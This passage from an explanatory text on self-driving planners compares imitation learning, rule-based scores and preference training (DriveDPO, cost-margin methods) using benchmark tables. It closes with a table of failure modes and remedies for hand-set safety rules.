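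Neural planners can learn the difference from examples of unsafe trajectories. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, train a network to choose among 8,192 fixed trajectories. In the first stage, the probability that the network should give each trajectory is proportional to

(similarity to the human)^0.1 × rule-based score

The score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort. A trajectory that causes a collision scores zero, so its target probability is zero even if it closely resembles the human's. The exponent on similarity is small, so a trajectory 100 times as similar to the human's gets only 1.6 times the probability.

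In the second stage, the network learns from pairs of trajectories, each pair chosen from 1,024 trajectories that it proposes. The better one has the highest combined value, and the worse one is the most human-like of those with a rule score below 0.3. Training raises the probability of the better trajectory relative to the worse one. This is a form of preference learning in which the preferences come from a simulator instead of people.

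Shang and colleagues tested each part on NAVSIM, a benchmark of four-second plans in recorded traffic. All figures are out of 100.

| Training | Avoiding collisions at fault | Staying on the road | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the human only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 82.5 |
| Rule-based score only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 88.8 |
| Both, then pairs | 98.5 | 98.1 | 90.0 |
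| Human drivers | 100 | 100 | 94.8 |

Imitation alone often took the car off the road, while the rules alone made it aggressive and caused more collisions. Combining them avoided more collisions than either alone and kept the car on the road as well as the rules did, which is good evidence for using both. Choosing human-like but unsafe trajectories for the pairs also helped. Simply pairing the best trajectory with the worst gave a total of 89.3.

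The total score is less impressive than it looks, because training used the same score as the test. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that this score can't capture every risk. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes, their planner succeeded on only 30.6% of the routes, barely more than an older planner's 30.0%.

Abouelazm and colleagues reach a similar result with costs. Their training favours the human's trajectory by a margin that has two parts. They tested the parts separately and together, on nuScenes and on 2.6 hours of driving in Germany that the planner had not trained on.

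| What sets the margin | Collision rate, nuScenes | Collision rate, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human | 0.20% | 1.71% |
| Collisions and leaving the road | 0.11% | 1.48% |
| Both | 0.07% | 0.68% |

In Germany, SparseDrive had a collision rate of 2.73%. Alpamayo 1.5, which has more than 100 times as many parameters, had a rate of 0.87%. These results are open-loop, meaning the planner never drove the car.

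The same study shows why this kind of training can't replace a filter. On nuScenes, the planner gave a randomly chosen unsafe candidate a higher cost than a randomly chosen safe one 86% of the time. In Germany it did so only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It still had fewer collisions there than the other planners, but its costs distinguished poorly between safe and unsafe candidates. A fixed distance check would not have lost reliability in the same way, although it also needs accurate perception.

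### Do rules bring hand tuning back?

Engineers use IRL to avoid choosing numbers by hand, but every rule in this section contains hand-chosen numbers. DriveIRL's filter has five. Raising the car's assumed braking rate from 2.5 to 3.5 m/s² would shorten the gap needed to hold a speed of 54 km/h from 35 metres to 24. After enough complaints about hesitant driving, a company might be tempted to make that change, and then others.

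Still, a few thresholds are easier to defend than many weights. Engineers can measure on a test track how hard the car brakes and how quickly it responds, but nobody can measure the correct weight for closeness. A minimum distance of 1.5 metres also keeps its meaning when engineers refit the weights or change other parts of the planner, whereas the effect of a closeness weight depends on all the other weights. A regulator can read five thresholds and dispute one of them, which would be much harder with the roughly 88,700 parameters in DriveIRL's scoring network.

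This defence works only while the list of rules is short. Xiong and colleagues' program produced 124 rules, each of them readable, but an engineer would struggle to predict what they do together. It therefore makes sense to keep fixed rules for collisions, the law and the car's physical limits, and to let people's driving determine comfort and style, where a mistake is unpleasant rather than dangerous. Even then, each remedy leaves some risk:

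| Failure | Remedy | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings can't set a price on a collision | Filter candidates before scoring | Another vehicle brakes harder than assumed, or the sensors miss it |
| The fit rewards closeness because drivers were distracted or the data omit a cause | Set a minimum gap that grows with speed | The car always drives at the minimum |
| The recorded drivers broke the law | Make speed limits, lights and signs fixed constraints | The car gets stuck where it needs an exception |
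| Two features rise and fall together, so their weights are arbitrary | Penalise distance from the engineers' weights | The engineers' weights are wrong too |
| One driver has supplied little data | Start from common values and adapt gradually | A bad driver's habits win in the end |
| The car meets something that no test included | Keep every cost function that fits the tests, and choose cautiously | The car stops for harmless things |
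| Passengers want a different ride from the one drivers demonstrated | Use comparisons, corrections and spoken requests to adjust comfort and style | Passengers misjudge what they want, or limits that are safe singly are unsafe together |
| A human-like trajectory is unsafe | Train the planner to rank unsafe candidates below safe ones | The ranking fails on unfamiliar roads, or the score leaves out a danger |
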